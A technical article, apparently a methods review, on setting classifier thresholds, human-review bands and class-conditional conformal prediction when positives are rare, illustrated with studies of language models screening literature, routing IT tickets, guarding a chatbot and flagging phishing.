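The cut-offs range from 35 to 97. Llama rated most papers in the bacteria review above 75, so people would still have had to read about 18,500 of the 21,116 papers at any of the standard cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75. GPT-4o mini's cut-offs varied much less. Sciurti and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same papers they used to measure performance, so the results overstate the method's performance. A majority vote of the three models with a fixed cut-off of 50 did about as well.

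Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their thresholds on 391 first-year students and applying them unchanged to second- and third-year students. These thresholds maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and ranged from 0.174 for XGBoost to 0.50 for Gemini. Among the second-years, the model with the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for positives and negatives, depended on how the thresholds were set. GPT-5.4 mini came first at a threshold of 0.5, Gemini came first at the tuned thresholds, and XGBoost came first when the thresholds were chosen to target a specificity of at least 80%.

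The thresholds set to reach 80% specificity achieved 76.8% to 79.5% on the second-year students, which is quite close even though the share of positives had risen from 16% to 24%. When positives are rare, even a small shortfall in specificity adds many false flags. In the running example, a drop from 80% to 76.8% would add almost 3,200.

Sensitivity targets are harder to meet on new data because the threshold is set using so few positive cases. If a team has 20 labelled positives and picks the highest threshold that catches 19 of them, that threshold will catch about 90% of positives in new data on average, not 95%. About one time in 20, it will catch fewer than 78%.

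Abogunrin, Rey Sieiro and Lane (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall*, calibrated GPT-4o's token probabilities on 20% of a finished review and chose a threshold for high recall on another 20%. On the remaining 60%, the model found 83% of the relevant papers, and 56% of the papers it flagged were relevant. They call the threshold a "control knob", but their conference abstract doesn't give their target recall, so readers can't tell how close the result came to it. Many review teams would also consider 17% of relevant papers too many to miss. The precision would be hard to match at 1% prevalence, because it would require a likelihood ratio of about 126, seven times that of the running example.

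Vote counts can also serve as thresholds. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on a review about automating literature reviews, using 2,000 labelled papers, 52 of them relevant. Zabaleta and Lin formed two panels from the best combinations of model and prompt. The rule they chose included a paper if at least three of five strong voters or four of ten more lenient ones selected it. On the test papers, it had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.275. Rules that allowed a recall of 0.98 or 0.95 had precisions of 0.411 and 0.450. With at most 52 relevant papers in the test, these rules differ by only one or two missed papers.

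Zabaleta and Lin then used the first rule on the other 40,981 papers. It flagged 4,165, and people confirmed 1,767 as relevant, a precision of 42%. Precision rose mainly because relevant papers were more common than in the labelled sample, while the false positive rate stayed at about 6% to 7%. People also checked 500 of the 36,816 rejected papers and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the rule missed about 147 papers, so its recall was about 92%, not 100%. Because the sample is so small, recall could be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

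The best threshold for a model can also differ from the best threshold for the system that contains it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put the typed decision model Jev in front of a small chatbot to block harmful requests, and tested it on 720 requests labelled harmful and 250 labelled safe. Jev's own classifications had the best F1 for harmful requests at a threshold of 0.60. The whole system, scored on whether it answered or refused each request, had the best macro-F1 at 0.74. One likely reason is that the chatbot refused 193 of the harmful requests on its own, so some of Jev's misses did no harm. The two measures also weigh errors differently. Both thresholds would probably be too low for ordinary traffic, where nearly all requests are safe, because three quarters of the test requests were harmful.

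In a separate check, Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60% of the data to choose a threshold that refused at most 10% of safe requests. The remaining 40% contained only 100 safe requests, and the threshold refused 14 of them. The excess of four could easily be chance. A team that wants to enforce such a cap should test the threshold on thousands of safe requests.

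## When should the model hand a case to a person?

A single threshold forces a decision on every record, even the doubtful ones. A team can instead let the model decide the clear cases and pass the others to a person. Researchers call this abstention, and they call the share of cases the model decides the acceptance rate.

### The review band

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a review, a person should decide whenever the probability that the record is positive lies between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, the model answers "yes" when that probability is above 80% and "no" when it is below 20%.

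This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which rarely fits screening. Suppose instead that a miss costs M, a false action costs F and a review costs R. A false action means treating a negative as positive without a check, for example by blocking a harmless message. For a record with probability p of being positive, leaving it alone costs p × M on average, acting on it costs (1 − p) × F, and a review costs R. The review is the cheapest of the three when

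R / M < p < 1 − R / F

If a review has a loss of 1, a miss 20 and a false action 5, a person should review every record whose probability of being a case is between 5% and 80%.

The band disappears when R rises above M × F / (M + F), which is 4 for these costs. At that value its two ends meet at 20%, the threshold that Elkan's cost rule gives when nobody is available to review. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that Chow assumed a review to cost less than an error and more than a correct answer. That assumption doesn't guarantee a band. A review that costs 4.5 costs less than either error here, but no record is worth reviewing.

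In the running example, the calibrated probabilities of the four groups are 37.7%, 7.0%, 0.47% and 0.04%. The top two groups fall inside the band, so 5,850 records go to a person and the model dismisses the other 94,150. The reviews cost 5,850 and the 100 misses cost 2,000, for a total of 7,850. Without a reviewer, the best policy is to act on the top group alone, which costs 12,950.

The model never acts on its own in this example, because no group comes near 80%. To reach 80% at 1% prevalence, a score would have to be 396 times as common among positives as among negatives, and the top score is only 60 times as common. At 10% prevalence, a case in the same top group would have an 87% chance of being positive, and the model could act without a person. When positives are rare, the upper end of the band usually has no effect, so every flagged case goes to a person.

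Like a single cost threshold, the band needs calibrated probabilities. If the team used the original scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.05, the model would act on the top two groups, send a person 14,920 records with almost no chance of being positive, and incur a total cost of about 40,000, twice the cost of doing nothing. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class does better. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) uses neither probabilities nor costs. It searches the ROC curve for two thresholds that keep the share of positives and the share of negatives sent for review under fixed limits. The limit on negatives is useful in screening because it limits how much people have to read. A limit on positives makes less sense, since most positives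 ought to reach a person.

Teams with a fixed number of reviewers can instead fix the share of cases the model decides. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that the best classifier without abstention is still the best one here, so the team only has to choose which cases to hand over. The best choice is the cases with the highest expected loss. Strong and colleagues, who screened MRI reports for spinal narrowing, handed over the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5, which is the same choice only if both errors are equally bad. If a missed case has a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 5, the expected loss from deciding without a person is 4 at a probability of 20% but only 2.5 at 50%.

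### Why the error rate of accepted cases misleads

The usual way to judge abstention is a risk-acceptance curve, more often called a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes how to draw one. Testers rank the cases by the model's confidence, keep the most confident share, and measure the error rate (the risk) among those, then repeat this for every possible share. The area under the curve summarises the result, and smaller is better.

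At low prevalence, a useless model can have an excellent risk-coverage curve. A program that answers "no" to everything with complete confidence accepts every case, has an error rate of 1% and misses every positive. The model in the running example looks worse. When it accepts only answers with at least 95% confidence, it decides 80,820 records and gets 1.3% of them wrong.

Calibrating the scores doesn't solve the problem. No group of cases reaches a 50% chance of being positive, so the most likely answer is always "no", and the model's confidence in that answer is highest for the lowest scores.

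| Acceptance rate | Sent to a person | Error rate among accepted cases | Positives missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 20,770 | 0.04% | 30 of 1,000 |
| 94.2% | 5,850 | 0.11% | 100 of 1,000 |
| 98.4% | 1,590 | 0.41% | 400 of 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00% | 1,000 of 1,000 |

All four error rates look good, but the share of positives that the model misses rises from 3% to 100%. A screening team should therefore divide the misses among accepted cases by all the positives in the collection. Sensitivity among accepted cases isn't enough, because the model answers "no" to all of them. That makes sensitivity zero in every row, even the second, where 900 of the positives go to a person.

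Such a summary can change little even when recall improves a lot, as Strong and colleagues' results on mostly negative labels show. They used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy instead of error. Further training of their small model raised its recall, apparently averaged over both classes, from 0.73 to 0.89, but the area rose only from 0.995 to 0.997.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes evaluating these systems by their plain error rate or by that rate added up over all acceptance rates. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) proposes choosing the accepted cases by AUROC instead. AUROC works better than the error rate when classes are unbalanced, but it still describes only the accepted cases and doesn't measure how many positives went to a person.

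*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports a minority coefficient, which is the share of rare cases among accepted cases divided by their share among all cases. On seven datasets, the coefficient fell for most methods as the acceptance rate fell, so those methods handed over rare cases disproportionately often. The paper treats 1 as ideal and anything lower as a bias, but in screening a low coefficient is usually good. In the second row of the table, it is about 0.11 because nine tenths of the positives have gone to someone who can recognise them.

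Counting misses also requires someone to check cases where the model's answer was accepted, and many teams check too few. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review on software testing, Claude Opus 4.8 excluded 2,067 of 2,245 records. People checked 207 of the exclusions and found one mistake. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong exclusions has an upper limit of 2.66%. At that rate, the model would have excluded about 55 relevant records, compared with the 178 records it kept. *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* rechecked 66 of the 663 records that Claude proposed to exclude and found no mistakes. That result is still consistent with more than 25 missed records, and the model had passed on only 24 for further review.

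### A test of abstention with explicit costs

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tests whether models should send IT support requests straight to one of eight departments, using a public dataset of 47,837 tickets. The penalty is 0 for a correct route, 1 for a person's decision and 5 for a wrong route, so the model should route a ticket when its answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. Gupta compared four classifiers trained on 33,486 labelled tickets with four language models: GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and small Qwen and Llama models. Gupta ran each language model with and without 24 examples in the prompt.

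The simplest trained classifier was a logistic regression on word counts. Gupta chose its threshold on a separate set of tickets and tested it on 9,567 others. The language models classified 1,000 of those.

| Policy | Routed automatically | Wrong routes, share of all tickets | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, route everything | 100% | 15.3% | 0.763 |
| Logistic regression, threshold 0.60 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 0.472 |
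| Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, route everything | 100% | 52.3% | 2.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, 80% rule | 1.9% | 0% | 0.981 |
| The other seven language-model conditions, 80% rule | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

Abstention cut the logistic regression's cost by 38%, and the other trained classifiers' costs by 36% to 37%. The logistic regression's threshold of 0.60 is roughly consistent with the 80% rule because its probabilities were too low. According to the published figures, about 85% of its answers with a score between 0.6 and 0.7 were right, compared with about 73% between 0.5 and 0.6.

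The costs are illustrative, so Gupta repeated the analysis with 16 combinations of review and error costs. In 14 of them, the policy chosen in advance beat both sending every case to a person and sending none.

For seven of the eight language-model conditions, the rule sent every ticket to a person. The models were badly overconfident. GPT-4o mini with examples gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 and was right 45.9% of the time. Isotonic regression on 500 labelled tickets cut the language models' calibration error from 0.33–0.59 to 0.01–0.05, but it hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC moved by at most 0.007). For GPT-4o mini with examples, recalibration turned a constant 1.000 into a constant 0.480, which is close to its accuracy but gives no reason to route one ticket rather than another.

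The share of the eight conditions that gave the same answer was a better guide than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.77 compared with 0.50 to 0.67. Measuring it takes eight calls per ticket.

Gupta's comparison doesn't show that language models in general are unfit for the job. The models were small or old, and the prompts named the departments without defining them, although labels such as "Miscellaneous" are hard to interpret on their own. Gupta also assumes that people always route tickets correctly.

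The 80% rule also doesn't carry over to rare cases. The largest department received only 7.7 times as many tickets as the smallest, and every wrong route counted equally. At 1% prevalence, nearly every "no" is more than 80% likely to be right, so the rule would send only the top group of the running example to a person and miss 400 of the 1,000 positives. A screening team needs a separate penalty for misses.

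### "Unclear" answers and answers nobody can read

Many prompts give the model an option for undecided cases. In *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management*, GPT-5.5 sorted papers into "Include", "Uncertain" and "Exclude", and had to choose "Uncertain" when the title and abstract gave too little information. People then assessed the first two groups and checked every exclusion. Having people check every exclusion is the safest arrangement, but it saves them little reading.

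How testers count "unclear" answers can greatly change the results. Suppose the model in the running example answers "unclear" for the 4,260 records in its second group, 300 of which are positive.

| Treatment of "unclear" | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Records to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the test | 86% | 38% | 1,590 |
| Counted as "no" | 60% | 38% | 1,590 |
| Counted as sent to a person | 90% | 15% | 5,850 |

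Leaving out the cases a model didn't classify rewards it for avoiding hard ones. Counting them as sent to a person reflects what a careful team would do and includes the reading time. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark of 18 language models and found that it had dropped papers the models couldn't classify. They recommend counting such papers as positives, because a person will screen them in the next round.

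Software can exclude uncertain cases without anyone noticing. The program in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) treats the model's decision as an inclusion if it contains the word "INCLUDE" and as an exclusion otherwise, so an answer of "uncertain" or a reply without the expected format would exclude the paper being screened. In one version of the system, low or medium confidence, or words such as "borderline" and "unclear", triggered a second call to the same model rather than to a person.

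In Gupta's test, 15.1% of the small Llama model's replies were unreadable when its prompt included examples, often because an introductory sentence used up the space allowed for the answer. Gupta gave these replies a confidence of zero, so every threshold sent them to a person. A stricter prompt with twice the space eliminated unreadable replies in a smaller test.

When a call fails, it makes sense to repeat it first, since this costs almost nothing. In a ChatGPT study that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, 1.7% to 2.0% of the records in three datasets produced errors, and new calls resolved all of them. If failures are random, only 1% of the affected records in the running example are positive, so reading them is not worthwhile at the 20-to-1 ratio. "Unclear" answers, by contrast, are likely to be concentrated among borderline records.

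A mistake in counting abstentions can reverse a study's conclusion. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) tested whether models withdraw their wrong answers when they get the chance. Its first version reported that DeepSeek-R1's choices were badly inverted, meaning that it kept wrong answers and withdrew right ones. But the software had counted 71 refusals as wrong answers that the model had kept. In the corrected data, the model withdrew all six of its wrong answers but also 95% of its correct ones, so its choices were still useless for deciding which answers to accept.

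Abstention can make flags more reliable. Kim and colleagues counted "uncertain" verdicts on possibly fabricated references as abstentions, and the language models' false positive rates fell as the models abstained more.

### Who takes the doubtful cases?

A larger model can sometimes take the place of a person. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to screen 9,515 papers, 11% of them relevant, from ten medical reviews, and sent its low-confidence answers to GPT-4.1. The results are averages over the ten reviews for three cut-offs.

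| Confidence cut-off | Papers sent to GPT-4.1 | F1 after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.5% | 0.553 |
| 0.8 | 8.1% | 0.560 |
| 0.9 | 15.0% | 0.563 |

Liu and colleagues settled on a confidence cut-off of 0.9, and the second stage cost about $4. F1 was 0.552 without the second stage, and the gain from adding it was statistically significant but tiny. They also chose the cut-off on the same papers they used to measure the gain. The larger problem is that the first model's recall averaged only about 64%. Most of its answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, and a second stage cannot recover relevant papers that the first model confidently rejected.

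Disagreement between models is another signal that a person should decide. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept a decision only if ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all make the same one. According to Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, people decide the remaining cases.

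Disagreement between two runs of the same model can help identify cases that a person should read. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions to screen 1,131 papers on how people interpret one another's gaze, and counted "unclear" answers as kept. Each run found about 83% of the 316 papers that turned out to be eligible. The runs disagreed on 94 papers, 29 of which were eligible. The known share of eligible papers was 54% among those both runs kept, 31% among those they disagreed on and 7% among those both rejected. Sending the disagreements to a person would therefore have recovered about one eligible paper for every three read. However, both runs rejected another 40 eligible papers, which a person reading only the disagreements would not have seen.

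### What happens after the hand-over?

Using a review band assumes that the person is always right. Figalová and colleagues measured how far people fall short of this on the same 1,131 papers, which the review's lead author screened alone and four trained students divided among themselves.

| Screening by | Papers kept | Eligible papers found, of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author | 477 | 262 (83%) |
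| Four students | 509 | 260 (82%) |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 papers | 493 | 261 (83%) |
| GPT-5.4, all papers at once | 391 | 211 (67%) |
| Lead author or students | 647 | 310 (98%) |
| Lead author or GPT-5.4 in files | 648 | 307 (97%) |

A single person missed about one eligible paper in six, as many as the model did. Two independent screeners together missed very few, and it hardly mattered whether the second was a person or GPT-5.4. The true miss rates are probably somewhat higher, because nobody read the full text of the 209 papers that all four of the original screening processes rejected. More than a quarter of the papers were eligible, so the study can't show how well people do when positives are rare, when they tend to miss more.

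If reviewers catch a share r of the positives they receive, the lower end of the review band rises from R / M to R / (r × M). With r at 83%, it rises from 5% to 6%, so the second group in the running example, at 7.0%, is still worth reading. If r is below about 71%, that group is no longer worth reading. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, individual participants looking for cancerous cells caught only 60% to 65% of them. Reviewers' misses add to the model's. If the model hands over 900 of the 1,000 positives and a reviewer catches 83% of them, the system finds about 750 of the 1,000.

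The lead author needed 62 seconds per paper and the students needed 86, so reviewing the running example's 5,850 records would take 100 to 140 hours. Hand-overs do have one advantage for the person reviewing the records, because 15% of the records they see are positive instead of 1%.

People may also behave differently when they know a model has declined to answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who treated hypothetical patients, based on real cases, with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The clinicians first decided three cases alone. For six more cases, one randomly chosen group saw all of an AI model's predictions. For the other group, the software hid the wrong predictions and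 displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or hidden.

| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden, clinician told so | 55% | 42% | 41% |

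Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal but did not reduce missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still shown may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

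The second explanation wouldn't apply to a yes-or-no screening task, which has no other predictions to look at. The earlier paper *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested a model that either showed or withheld its whole answer in a wildlife conservation task. According to Jabbour and colleagues, withholding reduced the harm from wrong answers in that task.

What the reviewer sees, and when, may matter as much as the threshold. Strong and colleagues gave 20 researchers, none of them spine specialists, the 30 MRI reports on which their model made its least confident predictions. The participants answered first. If their answer differed from the model's, they saw its prediction, with a reason for and a reason against, and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. The experiment can't separate the effect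 of the reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed, because everyone who got a second try also saw the reasons. But asking reviewers to answer first takes little effort, and it prevents them from mistaking a missing prediction for a "no".

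## Can an error rate be guaranteed for the rare class?

A team that picks a threshold or a review band on labelled records can only estimate how many positives it will miss in new records. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods from the late 1990s, turns a model's scores into answers with a guaranteed error rate. But the basic version guarantees that rate only for all records together, so at low prevalence it guarantees almost nothing about the error rate among the positives.

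### How split conformal prediction works

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model, a tolerated error rate α, and a calibration set of n labelled records not used in training.

1. For each calibration record, compute one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label. With a score of 0.30, a positive gets 0.70 and a negative gets 0.30. High values mean that the model was badly wrong.
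2. Sort these values and take the k-th smallest as the limit, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 1,000 records and an α of 10%, q is the 901st value.
3. For a new record, compute the same value for each possible label, and return every label whose value is at most q.

For a yes-or-no question, the result is "yes", "no", both labels or neither. A team would normally send the last two to a person. The guarantee is

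P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

and this probability is known as coverage. It relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the calibration records and the new record are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from a single population satisfy it. The new record's value is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first k places at least a share 1 − α of the time. The quality of the model doesn't matter to this argument. Random scores also get the guarantee, but the sets they produce are useless.

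### Why the overall guarantee fails the rare class

Suppose the team in the running example has calibrated its scores, so that the four groups have probabilities of 37.7%, 7.0%, 0.47% and 0.04%, and wants 90% coverage. The negatives in the bottom two groups make up 94% of all records, and their values are at most 0.0047, so q is 0.0047. Records in the bottom two groups get "no", and records in the top two groups get an empty set. Coverage is 94% overall and zero for positives, though the 900 positives in the top two groups would still go to a person. With a target of 98.5%, q rises to 0.377 and every record gets "no" as its only label.

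Overall coverage, C, is a weighted average of the coverage of positives, C₊, and of negatives, C₋:

C = π × C₊ + (1 − π) × C₋

Writing the C on the left as π × C + (1 − π) × C and rearranging gives

C − C₊ = (1 − π) / π × (C₋ − C)

When overall coverage equals its target, coverage of the rare class falls below the target by the common class's surplus multiplied by the imbalance ratio. At 1% prevalence that ratio is 99, so overall coverage can reach 90% when 90.9% of negatives and no positives are covered.

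*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) measured the problem in models that drug researchers use to predict the properties of molecules and decide which to test in a laboratory. One dataset records whether compounds cross from the blood into the brain, and 23% of them don't. With a 90% target, coverage was 98.1% for the common class, a surplus of 8.1 points. The imbalance ratio is 3.26, so the identity predicts a shortfall of 26.4 points for the rare class, which would put its coverage at 63.6%. Measured coverage was 64.8%, and most of the difference from the prediction arose because overall coverage was 90.2%.

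| Dataset | Rare class | Rare-class coverage, one limit | Rare-class coverage, one limit per class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Crossing into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Toxicity in cells | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

The failure did not show in the usual summary figures. On the brain dataset, the model gave a single label to 95% of compounds. Overall, 89.7% of those labels were right, but for the rare class only 58.4% were right.

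The identity needs the common class's coverage as well as the class shares to predict the size of the gap, so Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov go too far in saying that class shares alone predict it. The common class's coverage depends on the model's scores, so the identity carries over to language models but the percentages in the table don't. The model in the study most like a language model was ChemBERTa, which reads molecules written as strings of text. Its rare-class coverage on the brain dataset was 72.4%, better than the other models but still far below 90%.

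Good calibration doesn't prevent the problem either. In the running example, a 90% target covers 90% of positives only because the original scores are far too high. After calibration, the same target covers no positives.

### One limit per class

The remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each class, using only that class's calibration records. A prediction set then includes "yes" if the value for "yes" is within the limit for positives, and "no" if the value for "no" is within the limit for negatives. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that the guarantee then holds within each class and notes that the tolerated error rate can differ between classes. Researchers often call this method Mondrian conformal prediction.

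The guarantee makes the sets larger, as the table's last column shows. Suppose the team in the running example wants to cover 95% of positives and 90% of negatives. The top two groups get "yes", the 14,920 records in the third group get both labels, and the rest get "no". The model misses 30 positives. If people check every record labeled "yes" or given both labels, they read 20,770 records, the same number as with an ordinary threshold set for 95% sensitivity.

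For a yes-or-no question, the limit for positives is a threshold on the score. The team sorts its n labelled positives from lowest to highest score, takes the one at position α(n + 1), rounded down, and flags every record that scores at least as high. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the same idea to guarantee recall when detecting made-up answers from language models, calibrating only on made-up answers.

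The guarantee covers sensitivity and specificity, not predictive values, so a lone "yes" still has only a 15% chance of being right.

The method also does not find better thresholds than ordinary tuning. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, used it to check artificial passport photos against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and a neutral expression. For one requirement, a single limit covered on average only 37% of the non-compliant photos, and a separate limit for each class raised this to 89%. But tuned review bands wrongly flagged fewer compliant cases than separate limits did (1.5% to 2.7%, compared with 3.9%), and sent no more cases for a retake.

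Guarantees for several criteria at once are harder still. To get all 14 labels right for 90% of photos, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova used a standard correction that raises the target for each requirement to 99.3%. At that level, the method flagged essentially every photo for a retake. A review team that wanted to screen papers correctly on many eligibility criteria at once would face the same difficulty.

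### How many labelled positives does it take?

If α(n + 1) is below 1, there is no labelled positive to count to, and the method puts "yes" in every set. A useful guarantee therefore needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1

or 19 positives for a miss rate of 5% and 99 for a miss rate of 1%. At 1% prevalence, a random sample needs about 1,900 records to contain 19 positives and 9,900 to contain 99. At 89 seconds each, labelling them takes about 47 and 245 hours.

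With exactly 19 positives, the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring one, so it depends heavily on which positives happened to be sampled. These are the possible results in the running example.

| Lowest score among the 19 | Chance | Records flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13.5% | 5,850 | 90% |
| 0.15 | 42.6% | 20,770 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 43.9% | 100,000 | 100% |

Average sensitivity is 97.4%, so the guarantee holds. But about one team in seven would miss 10% of positives, and nearly half would have to read the whole collection.

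The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a team might draw, but the team draws only one and uses it for every later record. Vovk also worked out the chances for a single calibration set. If the scores have no ties, a threshold based on 19 positives has a 38% chance (0.95^19) of missing more than 5% of positives. With 99 positives and a 1% target, the chance of exceeding the target is 37%. For a 5% target, cutting that risk to 5% takes 59 positives, the same number that a test with no misses would need.

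More generally, the coverage from one calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration records, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. For a rare class, all 1,000 must be positives, which is every positive in the running example.

Experiments show the same spread. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) calibrated a model that classifies images of colon tissue, aiming for 90% coverage. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, none did. One of the passport requirements had about 12 calibration photos that broke it, and its coverage ranged from 60% to 100% over ten random splits of the data.

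### Risk control with an abstention band

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error. It limits the average of any loss that never rises as the prediction sets grow, such as the share of relevant items missed. As with the basic method, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes the learn-then-test method, which avoids that weakness. For each candidate threshold, the method uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds the target, and keeps the threshold only if that hypothesis is rejected. A correction for the number of tests makes the guarantee hold with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. The candidates can also be pairs of thresholds with a review band between them.

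*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the open-source library MAPIE, sets thresholds with statistical guarantees for a language model that checks answers for made-up content. The targets are a positive predictive value of at least 80%, a negative predictive value of at least 85% and an abstention rate of at most 20%, all with 90% confidence. The chosen thresholds were 0.40 and 0.50. On test data, the positive predictive value was 87.3%, the negative predictive value was 92.9%, and the model abstained on 8.1% of answers. Thresholds tuned without a guarantee also met the targets, with no abstentions, but the positive predictive value was only 80.6%.

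The example uses simulated scores, and half of the answers are made up. At 1% prevalence, the same "made up" verdict would be right about 6.5% of the time instead of 87.3%. An 85% target for the negative predictive value would be pointless, since a program that flags nothing would already reach 99%.

Other methods limit the error rate among the answers a model gives when it doesn't abstain, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). At 1% prevalence, a model that always answers "no" meets a 5% limit on that rate too.

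A guarantee for the flags alone would be more useful, but the model would have to abstain on many of them. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof by Kotte that if a share μ of answers are wrong and the target error rate is α, a method that makes no assumptions about the data must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them. In the running example, 84.6% of flags are wrong. For half of the remaining flags to be right, the model would have to withdraw at least 69% of its flags, or 4,050 of 5,850, even if every flag it withdrew were false.

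### Does the guarantee pay for itself?

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, combined conformal sets with explicit costs on 15 datasets from fields such as credit, fraud and medicine. The rare class made up 0.17% to 30% of each dataset. They trained seven types of conventional model and set the cost of a miss at 10 and the cost of a false flag at 1.

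With a 90% target, a single limit covered 30.5% of the rare class on average, but separate limits covered 92.2%. Separate limits also raised the share of records sent to a person from 12.5% to 38.3%. A version designed to reduce costs covered 97.7% but sent 71.9% to a person.

Singh and colleagues report that at a review cost of 0.5, their method cost 0.313 per record, compared with 0.510 for a threshold derived from the costs. However, their summary table lists the threshold's cost as 0.340, and its figures for the conformal methods seem to leave out the cost of review. The table lists a cost of 0.143 for separate limits. Adding review of 38.3% of records at 0.5 each raises this to 0.335, close to the threshold's 0.340.

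By those figures, separate limits save money only if a review costs less than about half as much as a false flag. In most screening, a false flag is an unnecessary review, so the two cost the same and the plain threshold would be cheaper. The benchmark included no language models. Singh and colleagues also warn that limits based on fewer than about 50 rare cases are unreliable.

### Guarantees on language-model scores

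Guaranteeing a false positive rate is easier than guaranteeing sensitivity, because it requires only labelled negatives. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated thresholds on 2,000 legitimate emails so that models screening for phishing and spam would flag at most 1% of legitimate mail. They compared these thresholds with ones tuned in the usual way on a separate validation set.

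| Model | Threshold | Malicious emails caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Tuned | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Tuned | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | Conformal | 73.2% | 0.5% |

Claude used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. One GPT-4o threshold flagged 1.5% of legitimate mail and the next one up flagged 0.1%, so staying below 1% meant losing a third of the detections. Averaging three runs gave 105 different scores and recovered about half of the lost detections.

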